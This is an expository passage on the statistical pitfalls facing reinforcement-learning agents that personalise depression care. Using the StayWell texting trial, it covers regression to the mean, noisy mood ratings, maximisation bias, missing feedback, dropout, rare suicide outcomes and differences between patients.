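Many episodes of depression end without treatment. *Estimating remission from untreated major depression* (2013) combined 19 studies and estimated that, among adults seen in primary care, 23% of untreated cases remit within three months, 32% within six and 53% within a year. The samples probably contained too many mild and moderate cases, so the rates may be lower in severe depression. *One-year recovery rates for young people with depression and/or anxiety*, a similar review of young people with symptoms of either condition, put recovery within a year at 54%.

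Scores also fall through regression to the mean. People whose scores are unusually high on one day are often having a bad spell or have overstated their symptoms slightly, so their next score tends to be closer to their usual level. The effect is strong in trials, because people volunteer when they feel bad and many trials admit only those with high scores. *Minimal clinically important difference on the Beck Depression Inventory* gives an example from three studies of depressed patients, in which even those who said they felt "the same" had improved on the questionnaire, by an average of 6.4 points in two of the studies and 4.4 in the third.

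StayWell's own figures show the effect at work. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of about 0.63 between a person's first and final PHQ-8 scores. For someone who starts at $x$, the usual straight-line prediction is then

$$\text{final score}\approx 8.34+0.58\,(x-11.10),$$

where 11.10 and 8.34 are the averages of all participants at the start and the end. People who began at 10 or more had an average of 15.18, and the line predicts that they finish at 10.7. They finished at 10.72. Those who began below 10 averaged 5.59, and the line predicts 5.1, against an actual 5.11. So although scores fell by 29% in the first group and only 8% in the second, this doesn't mean the programme suits people with worse symptoms. Any two groups chosen by their starting scores would differ in this way.

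*Placebo Effect in the Treatment of Depression and Anxiety* (Kirsch) distinguishes the placebo response, all the change seen after a dummy treatment, from the placebo effect, only the change that the dummy treatment causes. A trial needs an untreated group to separate them. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) pooled 37 trials, covering eight conditions, that randomised patients to no treatment, placebo or active treatment. Untreated patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations, those on placebo by 0.44 and those on active treatment by 1.01. Nearly half of the improvement after active treatment would therefore have occurred without the treatment's active part.

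The size of the placebo effect in depression remains unclear because the evidence is limited. Krogsbøll and colleagues attribute 35% of the improvement in treated patients to spontaneous change and 8% to placebo, but these figures rest on three trials with only 42 untreated people. Kirsch attributes 25% to spontaneous change and 50% to placebo, but these figures come from comparing placebo groups in drug trials with untreated groups in psychotherapy studies, whose participants may have differed in many ways.

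*Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* (Tong, Ho and colleagues, 2023) pooled the control groups of 107 trials of digital therapy for depression and provides the closest comparison for StayWell. Symptoms fell by 0.36 standard deviations within eight weeks and by 0.55 between weeks 9 and 24. In StayWell's control arm, symptoms fell by about 0.46 by day 61, on the border between those periods, so the improvement was ordinary for a control group.

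People on waiting lists improved less, by 0.23 standard deviations in the earlier period and 0.29 in the later one. Groups that only monitored their symptoms improved by 0.52 in the later period. The gap could mean that daily mood ratings help, but the monitoring figure comes from four groups with 192 people in total, and the differences between types of control group in that period could be due to chance (p = 0.07). To settle this, a trial would have to compare daily mood ratings with no contact at all.

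### How improvement misleads an agent

If people generally improve during a programme, an agent that judged its messages by whether people felt better afterwards would count nearly all of them as successful. Learning agents avoid the crudest form of this mistake by comparing messages with one another, because the general improvement cancels out if each kind of message is spread evenly over the programme. But a learning agent is supposed to favour some kinds of message as it learns, so the improvement may not cancel out.

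*The effect of cognitive behavioral therapy text messages on mood* (Arévalo Avalos, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed daily mood ratings from the first two phases of StayWell, which had 303 and 266 people. Average mood rose from 6.24 to 6.58 over the first 21 days in one phase and from 6.28 to 6.61 over the first 14 days in the other, then stayed level. The kind of tip made no detectable difference. But if an agent mostly sent tips on helpful thinking in the first week and tips on exercise in the fourth, the exercise tips would appear to raise mood by an extra third of a point only because they came later. The models in the StayWell trial took account of a person's average mood over the past week, which partly corrects for this trend, but the published list of their inputs does not include the number of days since the person joined.

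Regression to the mean also happens from one day to the next. Suppose a person's usual rating is 6, the correlation between one day's rating and the next is 0.3, and today's rating is 3. Tomorrow's expected rating is 5.1, a rise of 2.1 points without any intervention. If an agent tends to send tips on coping with distress after bad days, mood will improve after nearly every tip. To avoid crediting the tips for this rise, the agent needs a record of the person that includes the bad day, and it must sometimes send something else after bad days for comparison.

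### Measurement error and ordinary ups and downs

The remaining variation in a mood rating has two sources, which a simple sum can separate:

$$\text{rating}=\text{usual level}+\text{today's real departure from it}+\text{measurement error}.$$

A person's mood can really differ from its usual level on a given day, for example after a good night's sleep or an argument with a friend. Measurement error is anything that changes the rating without changing the mood, such as a hurried reply or a different idea of what a 6 means. One rating a day isn't enough to separate the two. If people rated their mood twice within ten minutes, most of the difference between the two ratings would be error, although some people would remember their first answer and repeat it.

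Researchers describe measurement error by a questionnaire's reliability, the share of the variance in its scores that reflects real differences. In StayWell, the correlation between first and final PHQ-8 scores was 0.63. This is a rough lower limit on the PHQ-8's reliability, and the true value is probably well above it, because real changes over two months also lower the correlation. If the reliability were 0.85, to take an illustrative value, the spread of scores in StayWell would imply that the error in a single PHQ-8 score has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Two questionnaires from a person whose depression had not changed would then often differ by two or three points, as much as the average fall over the whole programme. Such errors largely cancel out in an average of 300 people, but not when an agent or a clinician looks at one person's score.

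A person's daily ratings vary because of both measurement error and real changes in how the person feels. An agent that can't predict either has to treat both as noise. Asking several questions instead of one reduces measurement error but not the real changes, which the agent can only average over many days or explain with more information about the person. If measurement error makes up a quarter of the variance in someone's daily ratings, a perfect questionnaire would reduce the number of days needed to compare two messages by only a quarter.

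The effects an agent tries to detect are tiny compared with this variation. In the random arm, Figueroa and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.92 points in mood ratings. The most effective of the six kinds of tip raised the rating by an estimated 0.053 points compared with sending nothing. The standard error was 0.054, so the data are compatible with anything from a small harm to a benefit of about 0.16 points. The standard deviation of 1.92 includes both differences between people and each person's daily changes, but only the daily changes add noise for an agent that learns about one person at a time. Even if daily changes account for just half of the variance, the largest estimated effect is about 0.04 of a person's own standard deviation. The effect could still be larger for some people, which is the hope behind personalisation.

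### What 60 days can teach an agent

The following illustrative calculations assume that a person answers every prompt, that the noise on different days is independent and that the agent tries each option equally often. In practice, people miss prompts and the noise is correlated across days, which makes learning harder.

With seven options, 60 days give about 8.6 trials of each. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the person's daily ratings. If an agent tries two options $n$ times each, the difference between their average ratings has a standard error of

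$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n},$$

which is $0.48\sigma$ when $n$ is 8.6. Suppose one option is truly better by $0.1\sigma$, more than twice the best average effect in the random arm. The noise is nearly five times as large as the difference. After 60 days the better option will have the higher average only about 58% of the time, against 50% for tossing a coin.

The agent would need about 140 trials of each of those two options to choose correctly between them 80% of the time. Testing seven options that often, at one trial a day, would take nearly 1,000 days. Choosing correctly 95% of the time would take more than ten years.

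A trial that compares whole programmes faces similar arithmetic. The adaptive arm's PHQ-8 scores fell by 0.64 points more than the random arm's, which is about 0.13 standard deviations of the change in score. The number of people needed in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ standard deviations is about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}.$$

A trial would need about 900 people per arm, nearly three times as many as StayWell had, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d=0.13$. StayWell had a little over a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that small, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.1 points. If the true advantage is nearer the 0.4 points left after correcting for starting scores, a trial would need almost 2,000 people per arm.

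The agent in StayWell may have helped, since the 95% interval for its advantage over random messages runs from about −0.1 to 1.4 points. But the estimated advantage of 0.64 points is small for the effort. It is about the average change if two in every three people improved by one step on one of the eight symptoms, for instance from sleeping badly on more than half the days to sleeping badly on several.

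### Why the best-looking option is overrated

Noise also makes the agent overestimate whichever option it picks. Suppose all seven options are equally good. After 8.6 trials each, their averages will differ by chance, and the highest will be about $0.46\sigma$ above the true value. If a person's daily ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, that is an apparent gain of more than 0.6 points. Figueroa and colleagues' best estimate of a real tip's effect is less than a tenth of that.

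This is maximisation bias, which has already appeared in the two-stage analysis of drug sequences. Write $\hat Q(a)$ for the estimated value of option $a$. Even if every estimate is correct on average,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat Q(a)\right]\;\ge\;\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\hat Q(a)\right].$$

The left side is the agent's average estimate for the option it ranks first. The right side is the true average for the best option. An option can rank first because it is good or because it was lucky, and picking the maximum favours both. When the person receives more of that option, the luck does not repeat and the ratings fall back, which is regression to the mean again, this time for messages instead of patients.

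Each extra option adds another chance of a lucky streak and leaves fewer trials for the other options. The table shows the same calculation for 60 days of data and different numbers of options.

| Options | Trials of each | Chance that the better of two options, $0.1\sigma$ apart, looks better | How far the apparent best exceeds the truth if all are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 65% | $0.10\sigma$ |
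| 3 | 20 | 62% | $0.19\sigma$ |
| 7 | 8.6 | 58% | $0.46\sigma$ |
| 19 | 3.2 | 55% | $1.04\sigma$ |

The last row is the texting agent's full menu.

For an agent that uses Q-learning, the bias also spreads from day to day, because overestimating tomorrow's value raises the estimate for today. In the earlier example of day 31, the result was three points better than the agent had expected. If each of the 19 estimates for tomorrow had a random error with a standard deviation of two points, and the options were equally good, the highest would be 3.7 points too high on average, so this error alone could account for the apparent improvement.

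A developer who adds up the agent's estimates for the messages it rates highest will therefore overstate what the policy achieves, possibly by several times the real benefit. One remedy is to split the data, using half to choose an option and the other half to estimate its value. In the example of seven equal options, the estimated gain then averages zero instead of $0.46\sigma$. But the choice becomes less reliable, because using half the data identifies the better of two options $0.1\sigma$ apart only about 56% of the time. The StayWell team had a stronger safeguard. They compared the final PHQ-8 and GAD-7 scores of the agent's participants, which had not been used to choose messages, with the scores of people whose messages the agent had not chosen.

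Researchers can make the same mistake when they choose which result to emphasise. The 1.18-point advantage in mild depression was the most favourable of four subgroup comparisons, so it is probably an overestimate even if the benefit is real.

### Longer trials, fewer options and simulation

Running the programme for longer reduces noise, but only with the square root of the number of days. Doubling StayWell to 120 days would raise the chance of choosing correctly between the two options from 58% to about 62%, but people would have to answer twice as many prompts, and the right message might change during that time.

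Reducing the options to two helps more, raising the chance to 65% without adding a day. But the designers might remove the one kind of tip that would have suited a particular person. StayWell's data suggest that this risk is modest. Its first phase had only two kinds of tip, and the average ratings after each differed by 0.03 points. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues noted that the two categories overlapped considerably, so the agent's options would have differed little.

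Making the options more different would help most. The number of trials needed to tell two options apart is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between their effects, so options $0.4\sigma$ apart need one-sixteenth as many trials as options $0.1\sigma$ apart. An agent might learn something useful in two months if it is choosing between a text message and a phone call from a counsellor, but probably not if it is choosing between two encouraging sentences. Stronger options cost more and can do more harm when the agent chooses badly, which may be why learning agents so often start with text messages.

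The agent could also learn from everyone at once. Together, the 378 people in the adaptive arm tried each option more than 3,000 times, which is enough to easily detect an average difference of $0.1\sigma$, but the average may not predict well how an individual will respond. Partial pooling is a compromise between learning from each person separately and learning from everyone at once.

Arévalo Avalos and colleagues also recommend simulating the agent before a trial. For a game or a race, simulation can replace most real experience. Gazi and colleagues cite an agent that beat champion players of the driving game Gran Turismo after training entirely in the game's own realistic simulator. No simulator of depressed people is nearly as faithful, so success in simulation is weak evidence that an agent will help patients.

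Failure in simulation is more informative than success. If an agent can't find the best of seven options in 60 days when simulated people respond consistently and strongly, it is unlikely to do so with real people. A team can run that test in an afternoon, before enrolling anyone. The team can also check for coding errors by simulating a person for whom one tip works far better than the rest and seeing whether the agent begins to favour it. An agent that was sending everyone random messages, as in StayWell's first phase, would fail this check at once. A realistic simulation would also have to leave out about a quarter of the mood ratings, the share that people in the adaptive arm never sent.

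## Sparse and missing feedback

In StayWell, people answered between 74% and 81% of the mood prompts, depending on the arm. How an agent should treat the unanswered prompts depends on why people didn't reply. Missing replies are also a different problem from rare outcomes.

A reward is sparse if the agent always sees it but it is rarely informative. For example, an agent that earns one point when someone books a first therapy appointment, and zero on every other day, will mostly receive zeros, which are accurate. A reward is missing if there was a result but nobody recorded it, as when someone ignores a prompt to report their mood that day. Suicides and suicide attempts are sparse, but each does so much harm that nobody could let an agent learn by waiting for more of them.

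More people or more time will eventually make up for sparse rewards, but not for missing ones. Many learning algorithms explore by optimism: they start every untried action with a high estimate and let experience bring it down. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) explain in *Beyond Optimism* why this fails when some rewards are unobservable. Suppose the texting agent starts every tip with an estimated rating of 9. The estimate for a tip whose ratings average 6 soon drops to about 6, but the estimate for a tip the person never replies to stays at 9, so the agent keeps sending that tip.

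*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) points out that if even one reward is always hidden from the agent, it is not guaranteed to find the best policy. The paper's algorithm tries hard to observe each reward, then treats any it has never seen as the lowest possible. The texting agent would therefore drop the tip that gets no replies. That is a sensible precaution, but a mistake if the tip was to put the phone away and spend the evening with a friend, and people didn't reply because they were following it.

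### When people reply less on bad days

Suppose that after message A, half of a person's days are good and half are bad. The person would rate a good day 7 and a bad day 3, and answers the prompt on 90% of good days and 40% of bad days.

| After message A | Good days (7) | Bad days (3) | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 45% | 20% | 65% |
| Unanswered | 5% | 30% | 35% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

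The true mean is 5, but the mean of the recorded ratings is

$$\frac{0.45\times7+0.20\times3}{0.65}=5.77.$$

Message B always leads to a 5.5, half a point better than message A, yet the agent ranks A higher. Running the programme for longer only reduces the uncertainty around its estimate of 5.77 for A.

In general, if $R$ is the rating and $p$ the chance of a reply on a day with that rating,

$$\text{recorded mean}-\text{true mean}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p,R)}{\mathbb{E}[p]}.$$

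Real differences between messages are much smaller than half a point, so a much smaller gap in reply rates between good and bad days could hide them. If someone's good days average 7.4 and their bad days 4.6, and they answer on 77% of the good days and 71% of the bad ones, the recorded mean is 0.06 points too high, more than the estimated effect of the best tip in StayWell's random arm. This error cancels out when messages are compared if it is the same after every message, but not if one kind of message makes people's moods more variable or makes them less willing to reply when they feel low.

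### Three kinds of missingness

Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the patient, as when a server fault loses one reply in twenty. Deleting the incomplete records then wastes data but introduces no bias.

Data are called "missing at random" if the chance of a gap depends only on recorded information. In *Missing Data and Uncertainty in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Lizotte, Gunter and colleagues give the example of a clinic that measures every patient's severity with a cheap test, then gives an expensive test to 90% of the severe cases and 50% of the mild ones. Suppose the two groups are equally large and would average 20 and 10 on the expensive test. The recorded results average 16.4, although the true average is 15. Because the clinic knows everyone's severity, it can average each group separately and then take the mean of the two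 averages to get 15.

Data are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for everything on record. Replies to message A are missing in this way. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, a trial patient who drops out because their health has worsened since the last visit. If the patient dropped out because of side effects that the trial had recorded, the data would be missing at random.

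The immediate reason for a gap doesn't settle which kind it is. For *Patterns of Missing Data With Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Markowski, Smith and colleagues (2021) spent two weeks sending questions to 28 people in Nebraska who use drugs. They distinguished questions that people skipped, questions that expired, and questions that arrived before the phone was switched off or died. A phone's battery may run out by chance or because its owner is having a chaotic week.

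Wang and colleagues stress that the recorded data can't settle this either. The records for message A show a 7 on 45% of days, a 3 on 20% and no reply on 35%. Someone who had good days 69% of the time and replied on 65% of days regardless of mood would produce the same records, and that person's true mean would be 5.77.

Researchers can only look for indirect evidence of whether missed prompts are related to how people felt at the time. *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* followed adults starting outpatient psychotherapy in Germany for seven days. Participants answered 85% of prompts on average, and those who had just reported more suicidal thoughts were no more likely to miss the next prompt. The paper concludes that the data were probably missing at random. But this test used earlier answers, so it can't rule out that people missed prompts because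 of how they felt at that moment.

Other studies found mixed links between missing responses and mood. Among 302 heart attack survivors in *Real-life Psychological Experiences and Cardiac Autonomic Physiology*, those who answered fewer prompts tended to report slightly worse moods (a correlation of −0.22). In *A Change Would Do You Good…or Would It?*, a study of depressive symptoms in adolescent girls, those who usually felt less negative emotion were more likely to miss a later depression questionnaire. A designer therefore can't assume that a missing response always means distress.

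Outcome scores are also missing more often in ordinary care than in some research samples. In *Wish You Were Here* (Karin, Dear and colleagues, 2018), 17% of people in online psychotherapy for depressive symptoms (138 of 820) had no score after treatment. In *Predictors, Outcomes, and Statistical Solutions of Missing Cases in Web-Based Psychotherapy* (Karin, Crane and colleagues, 2021), 36% of 6,701 people in routine online therapy had no score after treatment.

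### How dropout changed the best drug in STAR\*D

Lizotte and colleagues tested how much dropout from STAR\*D affects Q-learning's recommendations. They reported results for patients who wanted to switch drugs after citalopram failed and were randomised to sertraline, venlafaxine or bupropion.

Lizotte and colleagues measured outcomes with the QIDS, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27 on which 5 or less counts as remission. A patient's reward was the share of a reference group of unremitted patients that had worse scores. Patients who recovered left the treatment levels and earned no later rewards, which is different from having rewards that went unrecorded. Without these rewards, the method would have counted early recovery as a loss, so the researchers gave patients who recovered at the second level two extra points.

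The team first excluded every patient with incomplete data. Q-learning then recommended sertraline for people with low starting scores and venlafaxine for people with high ones. To measure confidence, they resampled the patients to create 1,000 new datasets and counted how often each drug was recommended. The counts strongly supported both recommendations.

Among the severely depressed patients who later dropped out and were deleted from the data, venlafaxine had done worse than both alternatives. Its lead came from the patients who stayed. The votes didn't reveal this, because resampling shows how much an answer varies by chance, and every new dataset was drawn from the same unrepresentative group.

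The team repeated the analysis with multiple imputation, which fills the gaps with plausible values instead of deleting patients. This time no drug clearly won. The votes were split between all three drugs for severe depression, and between sertraline and venlafaxine for milder depression, where bupropion clearly lost. The trial's evidence for preferring venlafaxine in severe depression was therefore much weaker than the complete records suggested, though this doesn't show that venlafaxine is a poor choice.

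### What imputation can and cannot repair

Multiple imputation begins with a statistical model of how all the recorded variables relate to one another. For each missing value, the computer draws at random from the values that are likely for that patient under the model. It repeats this to make several complete datasets, which differ where the model's predictions are uncertain. The analyst runs Q-learning on each dataset and averages the Q-values. Filling each gap once, with the most likely value, would hide the uncertainty.

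The imputation model can use far more information than the final treatment rule. Lizotte and colleagues based their rule only on the starting QIDS score, but they filled in missing data using nearly everything on each patient's record, including side effects, which helped predict who would drop out.

Imputation works if the data are missing at random and the model is sound. It can't correct for ratings that are missing for a reason nobody recorded. The computer has only the ratings after message A, so it fills the unanswered days with the same mix of 7s and 3s as the answered ones, and the mean stays at 5.77.

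Extra information helps more the better it predicts the missing value. Suppose the phone also detects whether the person is active the next morning, which happens after 80% of good days and 30% of bad ones. Imputing the missing values from next-morning activity lowers the estimate to 5.59. This is closer to 5 but still above message B's 5.5, so the agent again chooses the wrong message.

Some developers give missing results a fixed penalty instead of imputing them. If the agent scores each unanswered day as 1, the lowest rating, message A averages 4.1. Message B averages 3.9 if people answer on 65% of days and 5.05 if they answer on 90%. The ranking then depends on which message gets more replies. Treating silence as neutral is no safer, because *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a missing response may mean the person is disengaging.

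### Evaluating a policy when bad results go missing

Two recent methods address data that are missing not at random. Both do off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform.

Wang and colleagues studied people who drop out and don't return. They proved that standard estimates remain valid if the dropouts' results are missing at random but can be biased if they aren't. Their correction weights each recorded result by one divided by its chance of being recorded. For message A, dividing the share of recorded 7s by 0.9 and the share of recorded 3s by 0.4 restores the true mean of 5. These chances are hard to estimate. To do so, the method needs another variable that is related to the result but doesn't itself affect whether people drop out.

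Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, use the patient's next recorded state as that variable, and don't need to estimate the chance of a reply at all. The answered days reveal how often each rating leads to an active morning: 80% after a 7 and 30% after a 3. If replying depends on today's mood but not on anything else that affects tomorrow, the same percentages hold on unanswered days. The analyst then looks for one value $b_1$ for active mornings and another, $b_0$, for inactive ones that give the right rating on average:

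$$0.8\,b_1+0.2\,b_0=7,\qquad 0.3\,b_1+0.7\,b_0=3.$$

The solution is $b_1=8.6$ and $b_0=0.6$. These aren't believable moods for any single day, but their weighted average is correct. About 37% of the unanswered days precede an active morning, so mood on the unanswered days averages 3.57. Including the answered days brings the average to exactly 5, and the agent chooses message B. Imputation from the same activity data gave 5.59 because it assumed that answered and unanswered days followed by the same level of morning activity had the same average mood.

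The assumptions are hard to meet. They fail if a quarrel makes someone ignore the prompt and also makes them more likely to stay in bed the next day than their mood rating alone would predict. The next state must also have enough possible values to distinguish the ratings. Recording only whether someone was active or inactive is enough for two possible ratings but not for nine. The method also fails when the next state is missing too, as when someone deletes the app.

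Wei and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on the records of 13,943 intensive care patients with sepsis. They hid between 20% and 80% of the sepsis results so they could compare each estimate with the one from complete data. Their method's estimates stayed close, while the errors of the other methods grew as more results went missing. This is good evidence that the mathematics works when an analyst controls how the data go missing. In a texting programme, however, nobody controls why a depressed person stops answering, and there is no measure of the person's condition as reliable as the physical data recorded every four hours for the sepsis patients.

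### When the agent drives people away

The agent can also cause gaps in feedback, because its messages can make people leave. The policy then determines whose results the agent receives. Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022) note in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* that in standard bandit models, the policy affects the rewards but not how long the user stays. In their model, dissatisfied users may leave and never come back.

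Whether an agent averages ratings or adds them up can determine whether it is rewarded or penalised for losing the most unwell people. Suppose 50 people in a programme are doing well, with an average daily rating of 7, and 50 are struggling, with an average of 4. A policy that keeps them all has a recorded mean of 5.5. Another policy has no effect on anyone's mood but annoys 30 of the struggling people into leaving, which raises the recorded mean to 6.14 and would look like a large success. An agent that adds up the ratings would prefer the first policy, because the second lowers the daily total from 550 to 430.

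Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, model how people come to disengage. Each person has a level of engagement $x_t$, which changes from day to day:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+b\,u_t+c\,d_t+\text{noise}.$$

Here $u_t$ is 1 if the program recommends an activity, and $d_t$ is 1 if the person does it. $a$ is the share of today's engagement that carries over, $b$ is the effect of the recommendation, and $c$ is the effect of doing the activity. The chance that the person does the activity rises with $x_t$ along an S-shaped curve. Adherence is therefore endogenous, because it partly depends on the program's earlier recommendations.

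Suppose being asked to do an activity lowers engagement by 0.3 and doing it raises engagement by 0.4. For someone at $x=2$, who complies 88% of the time, a recommendation raises the next day's engagement by 0.05 on average. For someone at $x=-2$, who complies 12% of the time, it lowers the next day's engagement by 0.25 on average.

Pulick and colleagues fitted the model to a trial in which 16 people received prompts to stand up or move at work. Prompts tended to lower engagement and following them tended to raise it, though these estimates were very uncertain. The researchers then simulated two years for each of 100 patients and measured how far each algorithm fell short of the best possible policy. Among the patients each algorithm served worst, the shortfall of the algorithm that planned around engagement was a third to a half that of the next-best algorithm. A shortsighted rule did well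 enough for some patients, up to about half in certain settings.

The simulated patients followed the same equations used in the algorithm. They never dropped out; the simulation penalized low engagement instead. The program also always had data on their engagement and whether they had complied. The study supports planning ahead for fatigue, but in practice an agent would have to infer engagement from patients' replies, which stop when engagement is lowest.

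Asking people more often to fill the gaps is risky, because surveys burden them too. But *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* explains that an agent that times its messages by people's moods must keep asking even after it has learned how well each message works on average, because it still can't predict how a person feels today.

### Suicide as a rare outcome

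Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 users a year die by suicide. If the true rate is $\lambda$ per person-year, the chance of seeing no deaths in $n$ person-years is $e^{-\lambda n}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda n$ is about 3. Seeing none therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, the developer needs about 30,000 person-years without a suicide, which means more than 180,000 people in a 60-day programme. If one person dies by suicide, the requirement rises to about 47,000 person-years.

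StayWell's 1,121 participants contributed about 184 person-years in total. A trial of that size with no suicides would rule out only suicide rates above 1.6% a year, 163 times the developer's target. To compare two policies, a trial would need about 235,000 person-years in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting that one policy halves the rate from 2 to 1 in 10,000 a year.

These figures also assume that the developer learns of every death. In the agent's data, a suicide looks like a series of unanswered prompts. If a third of users stop responding, as in routine online therapy, the developer can count their time as free of suicide only after checking, for instance in death records. An analyst also should not treat death as ordinary missing data. Wang and colleagues ask what a policy would achieve if no record ended early. That is a reasonable question about people who lose interest in an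 app, but answering it for people who have died means replacing the worst possible outcome with the score they might have had if they had lived.

Adding a huge penalty for suicide to the reward wouldn't solve the problem. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, 98% of trials the size of StayWell would have no suicides, so the agent would learn nothing about the risk. In the other 2%, it would probably attribute the suicide to whatever message it happened to send last. Assuming the worst about unseen results wouldn't help either, because the agent would have no data on how any message affects suicide and would have to reject them all.

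Developers therefore turn to more common signs of risk. Reported suicidal thoughts are frequent enough to study if the programme collects them, but the PHQ-8 has no question about them. Even a good question produces mostly false alarms when the outcome is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users will attempt suicide in the next month, and a question identifies 80% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. Of every 1,000 people, it flags about 51, of whom, on average, fewer than one will make an attempt. A message that reduces reports of suicidal thoughts may have reduced the thoughts themselves, or it may have made people less willing to report them.

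Keyword alerts, which flag worrying words in people's texts, have similar problems. In StayWell, 19 of 20 alerts were false alarms. That figure doesn't measure how many people in danger the alerts missed, which the team could find out only by checking on people who had triggered none. Someone who has stopped texting can't trigger an alert, so an agent penalized for alerts could reduce them by driving distressed people away.

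False alarms are tolerable if each one leads a trained person to make a phone call, because a needless call does little harm compared with a missed emergency. They are much more harmful when used as a reward, because the agent would adjust its messages in response to 19 false alarms for every real case. It is safer for clinicians to set fixed rules for responding to signs of danger, which the agent cannot change or experiment with.

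## Differences between patients and within one patient over time

Even with a complete and accurate record of everyone's results, an agent would gain nothing from personalising treatment if the same treatment were best for everybody. Psychiatrists often call depression heterogeneous, which can mean three things. Patients have different symptoms. They also have different prognoses, so some will recover sooner than others whatever treatment they receive. And they may differ in how much they benefit from one treatment compared with another, which is called treatment-effect heterogeneity. A personalised policy can gain only from this third kind of difference, and only if it changes which treatment is best for some patients.

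The table gives invented final PHQ-9 scores for four patients. It imagines two versions of drug B, and lower scores are better.

| Patient | Drug A | Drug B, if A's advantage is constant | Drug B, if A's advantage varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| 3 | 15 | 17 | 21 |
| 4 | 20 | 22 | 18 |
| Average | 12 | 14 | 14 |

If drug A's advantage is the same for every patient, everyone should take it, even though outcomes on it range from 4 to 20. If the advantage varies, drug A is still two points better on average, but patients 2 and 4 do better on drug B, and giving it to them lowers the average score from 12 to 11. The scores on drug A are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from records of patients who all took drug A whether personalising would help, however many patients there are.

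In general, if $X$ is what the agent knows about a patient and higher Q-values are better, personalising is worth

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a Q(X,a)\right]-\max_a\mathbb{E}\left[Q(X,a)\right].$$

The first term is the average outcome when each patient gets the best treatment for someone like them, and the second is the average outcome when everyone gets the treatment that is best on average. If two drugs are equally good on average and the difference between them follows a bell curve across patients with a standard deviation of 2 points, giving each patient the drug that works better for them improves outcomes by about 0.8 points per patient on average.

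### Different symptoms

Patients with depression differ in their symptoms. Fried and Nesse (2014), in *Depression is not a consistent syndrome*, examined the symptoms of 3,703 people at the start of treatment in STAR\*D and found 1,030 different combinations. The most common combination occurred in only 1.8% of patients, and 501 combinations occurred in only one person each. Those 501 people were about one in seven of the sample, so most patients shared their combination with someone else.

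The number of symptom combinations that qualify as major depression depends on how finely researchers divide the symptoms. Norbury and Seymour (2018), in *Response heterogeneity*, mention that the diagnostic manual DSM-IV allows 227 combinations, with groupings such as sleeping too much and sleeping too little treated as one symptom. Fried and Nesse found more combinations, so they must have separated some symptoms that the manual groups together. *Understanding symptom profiles of depression with the PHQ-9 in a community sample* found 167 combinations among people who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, but eight of these covered 55.6% of cases, and a quarter of the people had all nine symptoms.

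Fried (2015) argues in *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* that adding symptoms up into one score treats them as interchangeable and lumps together people with very different problems. This is a good reason for an agent to record individual symptoms. But two patients with different symptoms, such as one who lies awake all night and one who sleeps for 12 hours, may still both do best on the same drug.

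### Predicting who will recover

Prognosis also differs between patients, but it has proved hard to predict. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. The researchers tried to predict which of 1,513 patients would be in remission after four weeks, using 217 facts recorded at the start, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests.

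The measure of success was balanced accuracy, on which random guessing scores 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of remitting patients and the share of non-remitting patients that the model correctly identifies.

| Patients used to test the model | Average balanced accuracy | Tests better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients used to build it | 72% | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 60% | 3 of 5 |
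| Patients in a different trial | 54% | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in the fifth trial, after building it on the other four | 54% | 2 of 5 |

Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients may have differed too much between trials, that the trials may not have collected the most useful information, or that outcomes may depend on local circumstances. One trial enrolled teenagers and another enrolled older adults, but the models did little better even between the most similar trials.

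Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, blame the number of predictors instead. With 217 predictors and not many more than 1,000 patients, a model can easily fit chance patterns rather than real ones. Their own models used only 33 predictors: 30 symptom ratings, age, sex and whether the patient received an antipsychotic. When they added 184 columns of random numbers, balanced accuracy fell from 58% to 54% for the type of model Chekroud and colleagues had mainly used. Useless predictors alone could therefore explain the earlier failure, although differences between trials may also have contributed.

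With the shorter list, a combination of five models trained on 4,384 patients reached 63%, and 68% in three trials that had no placebo group. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* reports 63.5% to 65.7% for models that predicted remission after three months and were built on one group of people with psychosis and tested on another. Some prediction across settings is therefore possible, but Hieronymus and colleagues call their own accuracy far from clinically useful and warn that the models may partly be picking out patients who started close to the threshold for remission.

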